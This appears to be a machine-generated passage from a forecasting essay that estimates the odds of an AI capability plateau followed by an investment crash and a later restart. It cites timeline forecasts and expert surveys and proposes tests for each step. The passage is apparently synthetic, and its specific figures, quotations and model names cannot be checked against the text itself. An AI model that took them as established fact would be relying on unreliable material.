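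The prediction was about half right. On 20 November the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, erasing its gains for the year, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). But by 4 December the index was back above where it had started the year, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, had predicted in the same article as Jackson that valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic would keep soaring, which was closer to what happened at OpenAI. Even a complete collapse would not have supported the four-step forecast, because Jackson's reasons for the prediction were financial.

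### Published odds of a plateau

Probability estimates for a plateau are harder to find. Bengio called it "a minority scenario" without giving a percentage. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, regularly publishes forecasts of a related event, the arrival of an "automated coder". This means AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

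In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2 April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters' dates were slightly earlier still in the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (16 August 2026). The group's third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the probability at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90%.

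The remaining 20% differs from Halstead's chance of a plateau because it includes progress that continues but is too slow, and leaves out any plateau that begins after the automated coder arrives. The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude government-imposed delays.

These forecasts do allow for slower growth in investment. Lifland told AXRP that unless artificial general intelligence arrives soon, growth in investment, chip production and research staff will slow considerably within a few years, because none can keep growing at the present pace. The AI Futures Project told a reader who asked about the December 2025 version of the model that this slowdown spreads the later part of the forecast over more years. A shortage of money therefore mostly delays dates that were already late. A crash would cut investment much more abruptly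 than the slowdown these forecasts assume.

One of the methods the group added in August also gives a rough idea of how a plateau might look to investors. It links the leading developer's revenue to its models' ability instead of to the date, and AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, revenue would grow more than eightfold a year. If a plateau slowed that pace to one or two points a year, revenue would grow only 17% to 36% a year. The group warns that revenue also depends on other things, and more customers might adopt AI even if it stopped improving. But the difference in growth is large enough to justify putting the chance of a crash after a plateau at about even or higher.

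Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Sigmoids behaving badly*, was much more pessimistic about language models in *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, written around the end of 2025. Armstrong thought they were improving only slowly outside coding. A commenter replied that developers would probably train models with 100 to 400 times more compute by about 2030. Armstrong put the chance of this at "maybe 20%", but took the forecast to include qualitative improvements from the extra compute. The commenter answered that they had made no claim about quality, and that a burst bubble might cut the compute by no more than a factor of three.

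Armstrong's 20% doesn't imply an 80% chance of a plateau. By a bubble, Armstrong means that AI companies can't earn enough to justify their investments, which could be true even if AI transformed the economy. Another commenter thought a bubble was likely at some point but not yet ready to burst, because most of the biggest technology companies' shares were still reasonably priced for their earnings. Armstrong's description of progress as slow now looks wrong, since the ECI record rose from 154 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026.

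The best-known expert figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (November 2025), which reported that its panel gave a 28% chance of slow AI progress by 2030. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the "slow" scenario assumed large advances. The survey also framed its question as what share of panellists would later pick each scenario as the best match, rather than how probable each scenario was. A plateau that began by about 2027 would probably match the slow scenario best, so 28% is a very rough upper limit on the chance of a plateau that early.

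The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), comes closer to forecasting a plateau, though it included no question about one. In April and May, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and eight-hour tasks by 2030. Between those dates, the length of task AI can complete would double only once every 29 to 39 months. By the earlier calculation, progress would be that slow if spending on chips fell by between half and 80%.

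Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other. The panel's superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, expected AI to do eight-hour tasks by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

None of these numbers gives the chance of a plateau that begins by the end of 2030, but 10% to 20% seems a reasonable guess, because progress was still fast in late 2026 and several sources of improvement would have to weaken together. With even odds for each of the other two terms, the whole sequence has a 2.5% to 5% chance. The guess about the plateau is the weakest part of that estimate and affects it most.

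### How to tell whether it has happened

Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on tests in advance. To measure AI ability, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to* (2025) uses thresholds on the ECI, METR's time horizon and FrontierMath. Such questions work only if someone keeps publishing the scores, and METR's public series ended in May 2026. Forecasters could define a plateau as a rise of less than four points in the best ECI score over two years. They would have to use a single version of the index, because Epoch AI revises old scores.

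Tests for a crash need to specify how long prices stay down as well as how far they fall. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by x date?* (2025) requires a fund of seven large technology companies to lose 35% within ten trading days, for any reason. That threshold is clear, but a fund could lose 78% over two and a half years, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, without meeting it. *Bubbles for Fama* allows two years for a 40% fall, but counts a fall even if prices later recover. A better test would be whether a semiconductor index was still 40% below its peak a year later.

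Investment could count as having collapsed if the biggest builders' capital spending over four quarters fell by at least half from its peak. This test is more reliable than some of the signs Polymarket uses to decide whether the bubble has burst. The rent on an H100 could fall to $1 an hour during a boom because newer chips had made it obsolete, and a rich company could buy OpenAI when AI was doing well.

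The restart is the hardest step to test. ECI gains could return to six points a year, but nobody could tell from the scores whether a new idea was responsible. Forecasters would have to name judges in advance and ask them whether reasoning models would have counted as a breakthrough.

The dates would then show whether the events happened in the right order, since share prices have to peak after the plateau begins. If share prices kept falling from their October 2026 peak, the order would be wrong, because Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record for ability a month later.
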